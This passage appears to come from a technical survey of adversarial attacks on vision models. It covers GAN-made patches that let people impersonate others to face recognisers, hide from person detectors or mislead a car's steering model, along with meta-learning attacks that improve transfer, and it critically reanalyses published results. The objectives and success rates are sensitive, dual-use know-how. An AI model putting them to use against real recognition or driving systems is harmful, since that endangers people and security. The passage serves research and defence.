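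One AGN can produce many different frames, which defenders could also use as training data. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the frames do not depend on the attacker's face, whereas each 2016 design was made for a particular wearer. Sharif and colleagues attacked two face-recognition networks, VGG and OpenFace, and report an average impersonation success rate of about 70%, compared with 31% for earlier methods. They assume the attacker has the recogniser's weights, so these rates do not measure transfer.

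### PS-GAN's scrawls on traffic signs

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, attacked traffic-sign classifiers because people often see scrawls and stickers on real signs. Their generator receives a seed patch $\delta$, such as a doodle from a public collection, and returns a similar patch that misleads the classifier $F$. With $\tilde{x}$ for the photograph once the patch is in place, the objective is

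$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathcal{L}_{GAN}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|G(\delta)-\delta\|_2+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\log P_F(y\mid\tilde{x})$$

The second term keeps the patch close to the seed, and the third lowers the probability of the true label. The discriminator compares the whole patched photograph with the original, whereas an AGN's discriminator is given only the frames. Training therefore favours patches that suit their surroundings.

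PS-GAN chooses the patch's position with Grad-CAM, a technique for estimating which parts of an image influenced a classifier's answer. Let $A^k$ be the feature maps of a late layer and $y_c$ the score of class $c$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each map and uses the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{uv}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

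Each map has $u\times v$ entries, and the patch goes where $M$ is largest. To check this placement, Liu and colleagues retrained the attack at 64 fixed positions and recorded how much distortion each needed for a 50% success rate. The positions that needed the least distortion were in the region that Grad-CAM had marked.

The patches cover about 1.6% of the image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on digital images at two strengths of the seed constraint. The ImageNet test used four classes, and its seeds were pictures of apples, oranges and baseballs.

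| Images | No patch | Seed patch | PS-GAN, strong constraint | PS-GAN, weak constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 89.5% | 85.6% | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet, four classes | 87.6% | 67.6% | 25.0% | 4.7% |

Adding an unaltered seed picture of a fruit or a baseball lowered the ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 20 points, so part of PS-GAN's effect there comes from covering or cluttering the image. On traffic signs, the unaltered seed doodles lowered accuracy only slightly. Two earlier patch attacks, which don't have to keep the patch close to a seed, reduced accuracy on signs to 4.7% and 3.1%. PS-GAN reduced it further only when the weak constraint let it visibly distort the doodle.

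Liu and colleagues also tested patches made on each of seven sign classifiers against all seven. Patches made on VGG-16 reduced its accuracy to 31.3% and that of VY, a simpler network, to 1.6%. Patches made on any of the other six models worked better against VY than patches made on VY itself, which suggests that VY is fragile. Liu and colleagues report using 640 test images, but 47 of the 49 transfer accuracies are multiples of 1/64, and with 640 images only about one in ten would be. If they actually used 64 images, a gap of three percentage points is a difference of about two images.

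For the physical test, they printed four patches and put them on a "Speed Limit 20" sign, the only sign they tested. They photographed it from 1, 3 and 5 metres and at angles of up to 30 degrees. Accuracy fell from 86.7% on 64 photographs of the clean sign to an average of 17.2% with the patches. They did not photograph the sign with ordinary scrawls on it, but the digital seeds had little effect, so covering the sign probably doesn't explain much of the drop.

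### PhysGAN's roadside signs

A car's camera records a roadside sign for several seconds, from a changing distance and angle. In *PhysGAN* (2020), Kong, Guo and colleagues tried to design a single sign that misleads a steering model throughout the approach. The model outputs a steering angle, so the attack is meant to cause a large error in that angle rather than a wrong label.

The generator's input is a short video. The convolutional layers of the steering model turn a slice of 20 frames into a vector of features, and the generator turns this vector into one sign. Software tracks the four corners of the real sign through the video, so the algorithm can paste the new sign into every frame in the right perspective. The steering model then reads the altered video, and a discriminator compares the new sign with the original. The generator minimises the GAN loss plus a multiple of

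$$\beta\exp\big(-\ell/\beta\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the altered video moves the steering output. With $\beta=10$, this term is 10 when the sign has no effect, 3.7 when $\ell$ is 10 and 0.07 when it is 50. Once the error is large, making it larger brings almost no reward, and the discriminator dominates the training.

Each gradient therefore combines information from 20 real viewpoints, whereas EOT would sample simulated ones. The drawback is that the sign is fitted to recorded approaches. In the physical test, which used an Apple Watch advertisement and a McDonald's sign, Kong and colleagues filmed a drive towards a roadside board at 10 mph, trained on that footage, printed the altered sign and filmed the same approach at 20 mph. The table shows the average size of the steering error across frames for the model Dave-2, regardless of direction.

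| Sign | First ten frames | Last ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, original | 0.8° | 0.6° |
| Apple, altered | 3.2° | 11.2° |
| McDonald's, original | 0.6° | 0.7° |
| McDonald's, altered | 1.3° | 8.3° |

Both signs worked mainly at close range, where they filled more of the image. In the first nine frames, the altered McDonald's sign caused an average error of 0.8 degrees, hardly more than the original's 0.6. The claim that one sign misleads the model over the whole drive therefore holds better for the Apple advertisement than for the McDonald's one.

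Kong and colleagues report a mean squared error on Dave-2 of 73.9 for PhysGAN and 23.5 for the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, which they adapted to steering and optimised for a single scene. The 73.9 is exactly the average over the Apple sign's 20 frames, so it describes one drive toward one sign. The average for the McDonald's sign is 50.1.

In another test, a person rather than a model drove the car at 5 mph and applied the calculated steering errors by hand, one per second. With the PhysGAN sign, the car drifted 1.5 metres and reached the kerb in 10 seconds. It drifted 1.09 metres with the adapted sticker method and 0.47 metres with the original sign, which served as the control.

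### Searching the code of a fixed generator

Latent search changes only the input code $z$ of a pretrained generator $G$. If $A$ places the generated picture into a scene $x$, the problem is

$$\min_z\;\mathbb{E}_x\,L\big(f(A(x,G(z)))\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad |z_i|\le\tau\ \text{ for every } i$$

where $L$ is low when the attack succeeds. Backpropagation runs through the attacked model, the placement and the generator to the code. After each step, the algorithm clips any entry of the code that has moved past the limit $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 2, an entry of 3.1 becomes 2.

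The search space is small. One version of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, turns a code of 120 numbers into a picture with 49,152 colour values, so most patterns of that size have no code. The limit on the code shrinks the space further. BigGAN was trained on codes whose entries came from a standard normal distribution, and the largest of 120 such entries is usually about 3. Codes in that range give realistic pictures, but the generator has had no training far outside it and may produce anything there.

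Let $V(\tau)$ be the lowest attack loss that any code within the limit can achieve, and $V_{\text{pixels}}$ the lowest that any pattern can achieve. A looser limit admits every code that a tighter one does, so

$$V_{\text{pixels}}\;\le\;V(\tau_2)\;\le\;V(\tau_1)\qquad\text{for }\tau_1<\tau_2$$

Requiring a patch to look realistic therefore cannot improve the result of a perfect search on the surrogate model, and usually worsens it. The inequality doesn't cover victim models that weren't used in the search, so a realistic patch could still transfer better to them.

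### Dogs on T-shirts

Hu, Kung and colleagues, in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, published in 2021, used this method to hide people from detectors. A detector proposes many boxes, each with a probability $D_{obj}$ that it contains an object and a probability $D_{cls}$ that the object is a person. For each of $N$ images $I'_i$, the loss takes the box with the highest product:

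$$L_{det}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\Big[D^{j}_{obj}(I'_i)\,D^{j}_{cls}(I'_i)\Big]$$

A box with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 contributes 0.72. A total variation term, weighted at 0.1, encourages smooth patterns. Most of the patches show dogs because Hu and colleagues set BigGAN's class label to a dog. Their default limit of $\tau=50$ was far beyond the range of ordinary codes, so it did little on its own to keep those patches realistic.

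The table gives each detector's mean average precision on digital photographs of people. The value without a patch is 100% by definition, and lower values mean a more effective attack. AdvPatch is the pixel-optimised patch from the camera tests described earlier.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 72.7 | 74.2 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 61.5 |
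| Dog, made on YOLOv2 | 12.1 | 43.5 | 32.1 | 50.6 | 24.9 | 52.5 |
| Dog, made on YOLOv4-tiny | 34.7 | 37.8 | 21.7 | 46.8 | 8.7 | 60.0 |
| Dog, made on three detectors | 49.4 | 35.5 | 25.3 | 51.7 | 18.5 | 61.3 |
| AdvPatch | 2.1 | 22.5 | 8.7 | 12.9 | 3.3 | 39.4 |

The dog patches transferred to other YOLO detectors, but against Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design, two of the three did hardly better than a grey square. AdvPatch beat the dog patches on every detector. A patch trained against YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4-tiny together did worse on YOLOv2 and YOLOv4-tiny than the patches made for each of those detectors alone, although joint training should reduce overfitting to any one detector.

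For the physical test, Hu and colleagues printed the YOLOv4-tiny patch on a T-shirt at 40 by 30 centimetres. They filmed the wearer about 2 metres from the camera, beside a person in an ordinary shirt. YOLOv4-tiny detected the person in the ordinary shirt in every frame. It detected the wearer of the patch in 23.8% of frames in a laboratory, 24.5% in a living room, 38.5% in a hallway, 44.3% on a balcony and 43.1% on grass. This is a strong effect on the detector used to make the patch. They did not film a shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog or a printed AdvPatch, so the test doesn't show how much the optimisation contributed or how much the realism weakened the attack.

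Training with simulated distortions helped latent search only slightly. When Hu and colleagues applied rotation, shifting, creasing, blur and partial covering together, YOLOv4-tiny had a precision of 63.4% against a patch trained without these distortions and 60.4% against one trained with all of them, close to the 64.7% for a grey square. They suspect that none of the generator's latent codes produces a patch that survives so many changes. EOT can find a robust pattern only if the search space contains one, and requiring the patch to look like a realistic dog may exclude every such pattern.

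### Face-like patches and overfitting

The best evidence that a generator can improve transfer comes from Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*. (Their lead author shares only a surname with AdvGAN's.) A face recogniser $g$ turns a face into a feature vector and treats two faces as the same person if their vectors are close. To impersonate a target $x_t$, their method, GenAP, solves

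$$\min_s\;\big\|g(x)-g(x_t)\big\|_2^2,\qquad x=x_s\odot(1-M)+h(s)\odot M$$

The mask $M$ marks an eyeglass-shaped region of the attacker's photograph $x_s$. A pretrained generator $h$ generates a face from the code $s$, and part of that face fills the region.

Xiao and colleagues first showed that an ordinary pixel search overfits. As they raised the limit on how much each pixel could change, success on unseen recognisers rose until the limit reached about 40 out of 255, then fell. A search that began from the target's face also transferred better than one that began from the attacker's.

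The table gives impersonation rates for 400 pairs of digital photographs. Every search used ArcFace as the surrogate and succeeded on it at least 98.5% of the time.

| What fills the eyeglass region | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own face, pasted in | 37.0% | 30.0% |
| Pixel search from the attacker's face | 36.8% | 27.3% |
| Pixel search from the target's face | 49.8% | 34.3% |
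| Latent search with a face generator | 58.3% | 46.3% |
| Latent search with a car generator | 9.5% | 10.8% |

The face generator clearly improved transfer here, and it also beat both pixel searches on two commercial face-comparison services. But the pixel search from the target's face did better on ArcFace and CosFace when FaceNet was the surrogate. Pasting in part of the target's photograph, which requires no optimisation, worked slightly better than the pixel search from the attacker's face (first row).

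The car generator in the last row has the same design as the face generator and was trained on real photographs. Its patches fooled the surrogate but transferred much worse than unconstrained pixels. A generator therefore improves transfer when it can draw the features that recognisers use to tell faces apart, not merely when its output resembles photographs.

The code must also be flexible enough for the search to find a strong patch for the surrogate, or there will be little to transfer to other models. StyleGAN2, the generator that Xiao and colleagues used, converts its random code into an intermediate one, which controls each layer of the network. Searching the random code produced patches that succeeded against the surrogate 41.8% of the time and against CosFace 11.3% of the time. Searching a separate intermediate code for each layer raised these rates to 100% and 57.5%.

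In a small printed test, one volunteer wore eyeglass frames designed to impersonate each of three people, and Xiao and colleagues took 100 video frames for each target. They report how closely the recogniser's features for the wearer matched those for the target, with 100 as a perfect match, but not how often the wearer passed as the target. The latent patches scored higher than the pixel patches in five of the six comparisons, for example 27.2 against 16.8 for the first target on CosFace, and the sixth was nearly even.

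### From GANs to diffusion models

Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps, have since replaced GANs as the standard image generators. Hu and colleagues had expected better generators to close the remaining gap between their patches and real photographs. A diffusion model can replace the GAN in a patch attack if the attacker can steer its sampling towards images that fool the detector. Each gradient may then have to pass through many denoising steps, which would slow the search. Researchers were also still optimising patches directly on pixels in 2026.

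Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, avoid the denoising steps. Their attack works on digital images and uses only the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The encoder compresses a photograph into a code, and the decoder $\mathrm{Dec}$ turns a code back into a picture. Starting from the code of the original photograph, the attack minimises

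$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[J\big(f(t(\mathrm{Dec}(z))),y\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;|x^{adv}_i-x_i|-\epsilon\big)$$

The first term is EOT over random resizing and cropping. The second penalises changes beyond a perturbation budget of 16/255. Every ten steps, the algorithm blurs the difference between the current code and the original, which removes fine artefacts.

The Latent Transfer Attack was tested on 1,000 images and nine classifiers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its reported average success rate was 89.9%, against 83.4% for the best competitor, but both averages include ResNet-50 itself. On the eight unseen models, it averaged 88.7%, and the best competitor, a pixel attack called BFA, averaged 82.2%. The advantage comes from the four vision transformers, where the rates were 86.5% and 72.8%. On the four unseen convolutional networks, another pixel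 attack, P2FA, had a higher success rate than the Latent Transfer Attack, 94.5% against 90.9%.

Shaar and colleagues attribute the transfer to low-frequency changes, meaning broad shifts in light and colour. Their decoder produces such changes more readily than fine noise, and different architectures seem to be sensitive to them.

The comparison is not at an equal budget, however. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how close two images are, and a higher value means a closer match. If an attack changed every colour value by the full 16 steps, the PSNR would be

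$$20\log_{10}(255/16)\approx 24.05\text{ dB}$$

No attack that respects the budget can score lower. The Latent Transfer Attack averaged 22.26 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 steps. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it averaged 18.75 dB, or about 29 steps. BFA and P2FA stayed above 26 dB with every surrogate.

The penalty is too weak to enforce the limit. Its weight $\lambda$ is 10, so exceeding the budget by 4 steps in every colour value adds a penalty of only 0.16, while a successful attack can raise the classification loss by several units. The success rate also barely changed as the nominal budget rose from 4 to 32. Part of the excess comes from the autoencoder, since encoding and decoding a photograph changes it by about 13 steps even without an attack. The high success rates therefore come from larger changes as well as a better search space.

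### Looking natural, fitting the scene and going unnoticed

Looking natural and going unnoticed are different properties, though papers on these designs often treat a natural appearance as stealth. A patch can look natural by itself, as a good picture of a dog does, or natural in its scene, which depends on the object that carries it, since a dog suits a T-shirt better than a stop sign. A patch is stealthy if people who have no reason to look for it don't notice it. The table lists what each design imitates and what its designers asked people.

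| Design | What it imitates | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| AGN eyeglass frames | Real eyeglass frames | A user study comparing patterns with real eyeglasses |
| PS-GAN scrawls | Photographs without the patch | None reported |
| PhysGAN signs | The original sign | None reported |
| Dog patches | Photographs of dogs | 24, 24 and 10 people judged the patches as pictures |
| GenAP face patches | Photographs of faces | None reported |
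| Latent Transfer Attack | The original photograph | 8 people judged whether images were modified |

Hu and colleagues asked 24 people which patches looked natural. Two dog patches received votes from 66.7% and 75.0% of them, compared with 8.3% for AdvPatch and 50.0% for another pixel-optimised patch. Another 24 people compared generated dogs with photographs. All of them voted for a real dog, and 62.5% voted for a generated one. These surveys support the claim that the patches look natural by themselves, but they are little evidence of stealth, because a large dog on someone's chest may attract more attention than an abstract print.

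Shrinking the patch makes it less prominent but can also make it much less effective. In digital tests, halving one patch's scale raised YOLOv4-tiny's average precision from 17.3% to 74.6%.

A GenAP patch printed as a strip with another person's eyes and eyebrows may be a realistic picture of a face, but it would probably look strange on the wearer. Adv-Makeup, a meta-learned attack, instead imitates eye make-up, which people expect to see on a face.

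The study by Shaar and colleagues comes closer to measuring detection, although the participants knew that some images were altered. They judged 91.5% of clean photographs to be original, but only 19.0% of images from the Latent Transfer Attack and 19.2% of those from GI-FGSM, a pixel attack. Working in a generator's latent space did not make the changes harder to see. Participants judged 57.0% of images from DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model, to be original, but the attack fooled unseen classifiers only 45.9% of the time with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

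None of these tests measured whether people who had not been warned would notice a printed design. Stealth may not matter in some settings. Sharif and colleagues point out that nobody else needs to be present when a person unlocks a phone, but operators may watch the cameras at an airport.

### Does realism help transfer?

Hu and colleagues argue that making a patch more realistic necessarily makes it weaker. Detectors learn from large collections of photographs to ignore the variations found in them, so a patch that resembles a photograph is close to what the detector already ignores. To test this, they made five patches from codes with different maximum entries and asked ten people to rank them by naturalness. The less natural patches were stronger. Similarly, when PS-GAN's patch was allowed to depart further from its doodle, accuracy on signs fell from 12.5% to 1.5%. In the Latent Transfer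 Attack, stronger smoothing improved the images but reduced average success from 97.8% to 82.3%.

Xiao and colleagues reply that an unconstrained search fits the patch largely to quirks of the surrogate model. A generator restricts the search, which makes the patch weaker against the surrogate but may make it stronger against other models. Their CIFAR-10 experiment helps separate this effect from the effect of depicting the target class in the patch. The table shows targeted attack success for a patch that covers a quarter of the image, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

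| Patch | ResNet-50 | Average of four unseen classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 86.5% | 30.5% |
| Latent search, no class set | 33.3% | 25.6% |
| Generated picture of the target class, not optimised | 29.9% | 32.1% |
| Latent search within the target class | 96.9% | 80.1% |

The search with no class set overfits very little, since it does almost as well on unseen classifiers as on ResNet-50. But it is so weak on ResNet-50 that it still transfers worse than the pixel search. An ordinary generated picture of the target class, with no optimisation, transfers slightly better than the pixel search. Combining the class label with a search is far more effective than either alone, although the two latent searches also used different code spaces.

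The generator therefore helps transfer mainly because it can draw the target. Labeling an image "frog" when a realistic frog fills a quarter of it is also a less surprising mistake than one caused by abstract noise. For face impersonation, the attacker can likewise choose a generator that draws the relevant features. An attack that hides a person from a detector has no such target to draw, and a generator of dog images has no obvious way to depict the absence of a person.

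## Meta-learning for unseen images and unseen models

Most of the generators described so far are trained only before the attack begins. If Tricker is used against a detector it wasn't trained on, or a printer shifts a patch's colours, the attacker has to accept a lower success rate or retrain the generator. For physical attacks, retraining can also require new prints and photographs.

Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks and optimizes it to perform well after a short adaptation to each one. Ideally, an attacker facing a new classifier would then need only a few examples and a few training steps. Researchers have applied it to generators, surrogate models and the perturbation of a single image.

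### Adapting on one set and judging on another

Each training task $\tau$ has a support set $S_\tau$, on which the model adapts, and a query set $Q_\tau$, on which the algorithm judges the adapted model. Let $\theta$ be the starting weights and $a$ the learning rate of the inner loop. One step of adaptation gives

$$\theta'_\tau=\theta-a\,\nabla_\theta L_{S_\tau}(\theta)$$

The outer loop looks for starting weights that work well after this step:

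$$\min_\theta\sum_\tau L_{Q_\tau}(\theta'_\tau)$$

The algorithm uses the adapted weights only for their own task and then discards them. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2019), which uses meta-learning for defence, explains that the query loss represents performance on test data after fine-tuning on the support data. A model that had only memorised its support examples would do badly on the query set.

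Suppose the model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and the support loss is $(\theta-4)^2$. The gradient at the start is −8, so with an inner rate of 0.25 the adapted value is 2. If the query loss is $(\theta'-5)^2$, the adapted model has a loss of 9, compared with 25 for the unadapted one. To improve the start, the outer loop needs to know how the query loss changes with $\theta$:

$$\frac{dL_Q}{d\theta}=2(\theta'-5)\cdot\frac{d\theta'}{d\theta}=-6\times 0.5=-3$$

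The factor of 0.5 appears because raising the starting value by 1 raises the adapted value by only 0.5. In a neural network, this factor involves second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so some methods leave it out, which gives −6 in this example. Leaving it out here only makes the step longer, but with many weights the factor is a matrix, and omitting it can also change the step's direction.

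A model that is a good starting point for adaptation can perform poorly before it adapts. Suppose task A has the loss $\theta^2$ and task B has the loss $3(\theta-4)^2$, on both the support and query sets, and the inner learning rate is 0.125. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the two losses, while meta-learning minimises their sum after one inner gradient step on each task.

| Training | Start | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after one step |
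|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 12 | 5.25 |
| Meta-learning | 1 | 28 | 2.25 |

One step covers three quarters of the distance to B's minimum but only a quarter of the distance to A's, so it is better to start near A. Similarly, a meta-learned generator could do worse than an ordinary one if the attacker uses it without adapting it.

### Meta-Attack

Feng, Wu and colleagues (*Meta-Attack*, 2021) applied this kind of training to printed adversarial examples. They criticise most earlier physical attacks for trying to simulate every possible condition, which requires more manual work and another long optimisation for each new image or classifier.

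Their method trains a generative model, which *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* describes as a GAN, and simulates distortions of colour and shape. A training task consists of a support set, a query set and a target classifier. If $\theta$ now stands for the generator's weights and $f_\tau$ for the task's classifier, the two loops in their simplest form become

$$\theta'_\tau=\theta-a\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;S_\tau,f_\tau),\qquad \min_\theta\sum_\tau L(\theta'_\tau;Q_\tau,f_\tau)$$

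where $L$ is the attack loss, averaged over distortions as in EOT. For a new task, the generator adapts using a few digital images and a few physical ones, meaning pictures that have passed through the physical channel.

Attacks such as TTP don't adapt to the model they target, so they depend on weaknesses that different models share. Meta-training across tasks with different classifiers instead optimizes the generator's initialization for quick adaptation to a new classifier, so that it can also exploit weaknesses specific to that classifier.

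Feng and colleagues call their method "class-agnostic and model-agnostic", meaning that it generalises to new images and new classifiers. In the name of the standard two-loop algorithm, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), "model-agnostic" instead means that the algorithm can train any model that learns by gradient descent.

Feng and colleagues report better robustness and generalisation than the leading physical attacks of the time, on two benchmark datasets and in four experimental settings. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* puts Meta-Attack's success rate on captured images at 95.2%, but this figure is hard to compare with results for other physical attacks because the survey does not give the viewing conditions, the number of photographs or the rates of competing methods. The survey also lists Meta-Attack as changing pixels across a flat image, so the attacker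 has to print the whole picture and cannot just add a patch to a scene.

The survey classifies Meta-Attack as white-box, which matters more for transfer. If the adaptation step is also white-box, the generator follows the new classifier's gradients, so the attacker needs that classifier's weights. The advantage over EOT would then be less work for each new image or model, but only for models whose weights the attacker can obtain. A journal successor, Meta-GAN Attack, appeared in 2024.

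### Training on scans without meta-learning

Two of Meta-Attack's co-authors also took part in a related project that used no meta-learning. In a patent application assigned to Tencent, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Method and Apparatus of Adversarial Attack Model*, describe a GAN with the objective

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathcal{L}_{GAN}(x,x_p)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{adv}\big(f(r(G(x))),y^{*}\big)\Big]$$

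Here $x_p$ is a printed and scanned copy of the training image $x$, $r$ is a random geometric transformation such as a rotation, and the attack weight $\lambda$ lies between 5 and 20. Unlike AdvGAN's discriminator, which doesn't use scans, this discriminator compares the perturbed images with scans, so the generator learns to produce images that already look printed. This should make the generator avoid colours and fine details that printing would destroy.

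Li and colleagues printed and scanned 100 ImageNet images and cut matching crops from the files and the scans. Training lasted 200 epochs, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, rescaling to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the original size, and added colour noise. They then attacked VGG-16 with two target labels per image. They report higher success rates than three earlier physical methods (EOT, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and the learned print simulation of Jan and colleagues), both for the digital files and for scans of the prints.

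The competing methods could change each colour value by at most 30 on a 0–255 scale, but only the discriminator limited the generator's changes, so they may have been larger. A flatbed scanner also avoids the angled views and uneven lighting that can occur with a camera.

The generator attacked the same 100 images it was trained on, so the experiment provides no evidence about how it performs on new images. The patent application proposes training a universal version on many random crops and applying it to other images. Meta-Attack addresses the same problem by training the generator to adapt.

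### Holding out a surrogate for every step

In *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues use the two loops without training a network. Their attack, MGAA, adjusts the pixels of one image using ten surrogate models. In each of 40 rounds, it draws six of them at random. It combines the class scores of five as an ensemble and uses the sixth to simulate an unseen victim model.

From the current image $x_i$, the algorithm takes $K$ gradient steps against the ensemble, which lead to a temporary image $x_{i,K}$. It then computes the held-out model's gradient at that temporary image, but applies the resulting step to the image from the start of the round:

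$$x_{i+1}=x_i+\beta\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J_{\text{held-out}}(x_{i,K},y)\big)$$

Suppose a pixel is 100 and the ensemble raises it by 1 in each of five steps, to 105. If the held-out model's gradient at the temporary image is negative, the round ends with the pixel at 99.6, because $\beta$ is 16/40, or 0.4. The ensemble's steps only determine where the algorithm measures the held-out gradient. Over 40 rounds the pixel can move by at most 16, so in this basic form the perturbation stays within the budget.

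Yuan and colleagues justify the method with a first-order approximation. If $g$ is the ensemble's gradient and $h$ the held-out model's gradient, both measured at $x$, then

$$J_{\text{held-out}}(x+\alpha g)\approx J_{\text{held-out}}(x)+\alpha\,g\cdot h$$

Maximising the right-hand side favours images where the two gradients point the same way, and a step that suits both models is more likely to suit an unseen one. The MGAA paper describes the last term as a cosine similarity, but it is a dot product, which also grows when the gradients get longer. MGAA also ignores how the temporary image depends on $x_i$, the same shortcut that turned −3 into −6 above, so it follows only part of the dot product's gradient.

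MGAA is inspired by meta-learning but, as its paper acknowledges, is not a meta-learning framework. Nothing it computes for one image carries over to the next, so it belongs with the per-image gradient attacks.

The table gives average success rates for targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, and TI-DIM also smooths the gradient. The versions without MGAA also use an ensemble.

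| Attack | Surrogates, without MGAA | Surrogates, with MGAA | Five unseen models, without MGAA | Five unseen models, with MGAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 75.8% | 96.3% | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| DIM | 67.4% | 95.1% | 19.4% | 47.9% |
| TI-DIM | 42.9% | 85.5% | 23.9% | 38.2% |

MGAA improves every average. The one drop in the published results, from 39.6% to 37.3% for TI-DIM on an adversarially trained Inception v3, is probably due to two swapped numbers in that row, because the averages are correct only if the 39.6% should be 20.3%.

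Some of the gain in targeted attacks may come from extra computation. Without MGAA, DIM succeeded on only 67.4% of images against the surrogates it attacked directly, which suggests that 40 steps were too few. Wang and colleagues give targeted attacks 300 steps in their benchmark. MGAA does much more work per round. In the untargeted tests, where MGAA used eight inner steps, DIM took 69 seconds per image with it and 22 seconds without it.

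For untargeted attacks, Yuan and colleagues compared methods at nearly equal running time by cutting MGAA from 40 rounds to 10. It still beat TI-DIM with its usual 40 steps. They also varied the number of ensemble steps in each round's inner loop. With one step, MGAA combined with TI-DIM averaged 92.0% on six unseen models, about the same as TI-DIM alone (92.1%). With eight steps, the average rose to 94.7%. Holding out a surrogate made little difference until the algorithm moved several steps away from the current image before measuring the held-out gradient.

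### Making tasks from one surrogate

An attacker may not have ten suitable models. In *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*, Fang, Li and colleagues attribute poor transfer to overfitting to a single surrogate and to a specific data pattern. Their method, LLTA, creates tasks by altering both the image and the surrogate, then divides them into a support set and a query set. It computes a temporary perturbation from the support tasks, then uses the query tasks to determine the actual update.

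Altered copies of one surrogate share most of its weights, so they probably share many of the weaknesses specific to it. Averaging over them should reduce overfitting less than averaging over independently trained models would.

LLTA nevertheless does well in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with an average success rate of 68.7%, compared with 38.3% for momentum alone. But GRA, which changes only how the attack computes the gradient, averages 67.9% without meta-learning. So although the benchmark is good evidence that LLTA works, it only weakly supports meta-learning as the reason. The averages for momentum and GRA include the surrogate, on which both succeed more than 97% of the time. Without it, momentum's average falls to 33.1%.

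### Training the surrogate

Another approach keeps the attack ordinary and trains the surrogate, so that adversarial examples made on it fool other models. The result is a meta-surrogate model. If $A_\phi(x)$ is the adversarial example that a gradient attack makes on a surrogate with weights $\phi$, and $f_1,\dots,f_M$ are the models available for training, the objective is

$$\max_\phi\;\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_x\,J\big(f_m(A_\phi(x)),y\big)$$

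The attack is the inner loop, and training the surrogate is the outer loop. The outer loop updates $\phi$ by differentiating through the steps of the attack. The sign function in I-FGSM prevents this because its slope is zero almost everywhere, so training requires a smoother attack.

Training a meta-surrogate takes a lot of compute, but the attacker does it only once. Every image still needs its own gradient attack afterwards, unlike with a generator.

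Wang and colleagues report an average of 47.0% for a meta-surrogate, compared with 38.3% for momentum on an ordinary surrogate and 52.7% for VMI-FGSM, which adjusts each gradient using the gradients of nearby images. Improving the attack helped more than replacing the surrogate in this benchmark, though an attacker could do both.

### Generators that learn from the victim's answers

Attacks that query the victim model often need many queries if they start from scratch on each image. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number by reusing feedback from earlier attacks. Its method, MCG, treats the attack on each image as a task and meta-trains a generator. Meta-training against the victim would itself take many queries, so MCG trains the generator on a surrogate model and then fine-tunes it using the victim's outputs.

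They call reusing feedback between images "example-level adversarial transferability", though "transferability" usually means transfer between models. MCG relies on both, since its generator transfers from old images to new ones and from the surrogate model to the victim.

The earlier paper *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2019) meta-learns a network that estimates the victim's gradient from a small number of queries. (Yuan and colleagues call this method "Meta-Attack", but it is unrelated to the printed attack by Feng and colleagues.) In one targeted comparison, the meta-learned attack succeeded every time, using 1,299 queries on average. Opt-attack also succeeded every time but used 99,661. The comparison is uneven because Opt-attack uses only the victim's predicted label, while the meta-learned attack also uses the class probabilities, which give far more information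 per query.

Other methods meta-learn a smaller part of the attack. *Meta Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) describes a starting perturbation that needs only one gradient step to fit a new image. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) replaces the hand-written update rule with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. It uses the resulting attack to evaluate defences. Defenders can use meta-learning too, as in *Meta Adversarial Training Against Universal Patches*.

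### Face recognition and matching people across cameras

Adv-Makeup, the attack that imitates eye make-up, meta-trains its generator over several face recognisers. Each round uses some of the recognisers to train the generator and another to test it. MGAA divides its models similarly, but Adv-Makeup stores what it learns in the generator's weights, so it can be reused on new faces.

A related problem arises in person re-identification, where a model has to recognise the same person in pictures from different cameras. *Towards Robust Person Re-Identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers* (2022) warns that a generator trained on one dataset may be sensitive to differences in another, particularly in colour, which varies from camera to camera. The paper's attack combines several kinds of distortion and uses meta-learning to prepare for such changes.

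In this setting, the training tasks have to vary in dataset as well as model. If every task used pictures from the same cameras, the generator could learn to adapt to a new model but still fail on pictures with different colours.

### When the new task is unlike the training tasks

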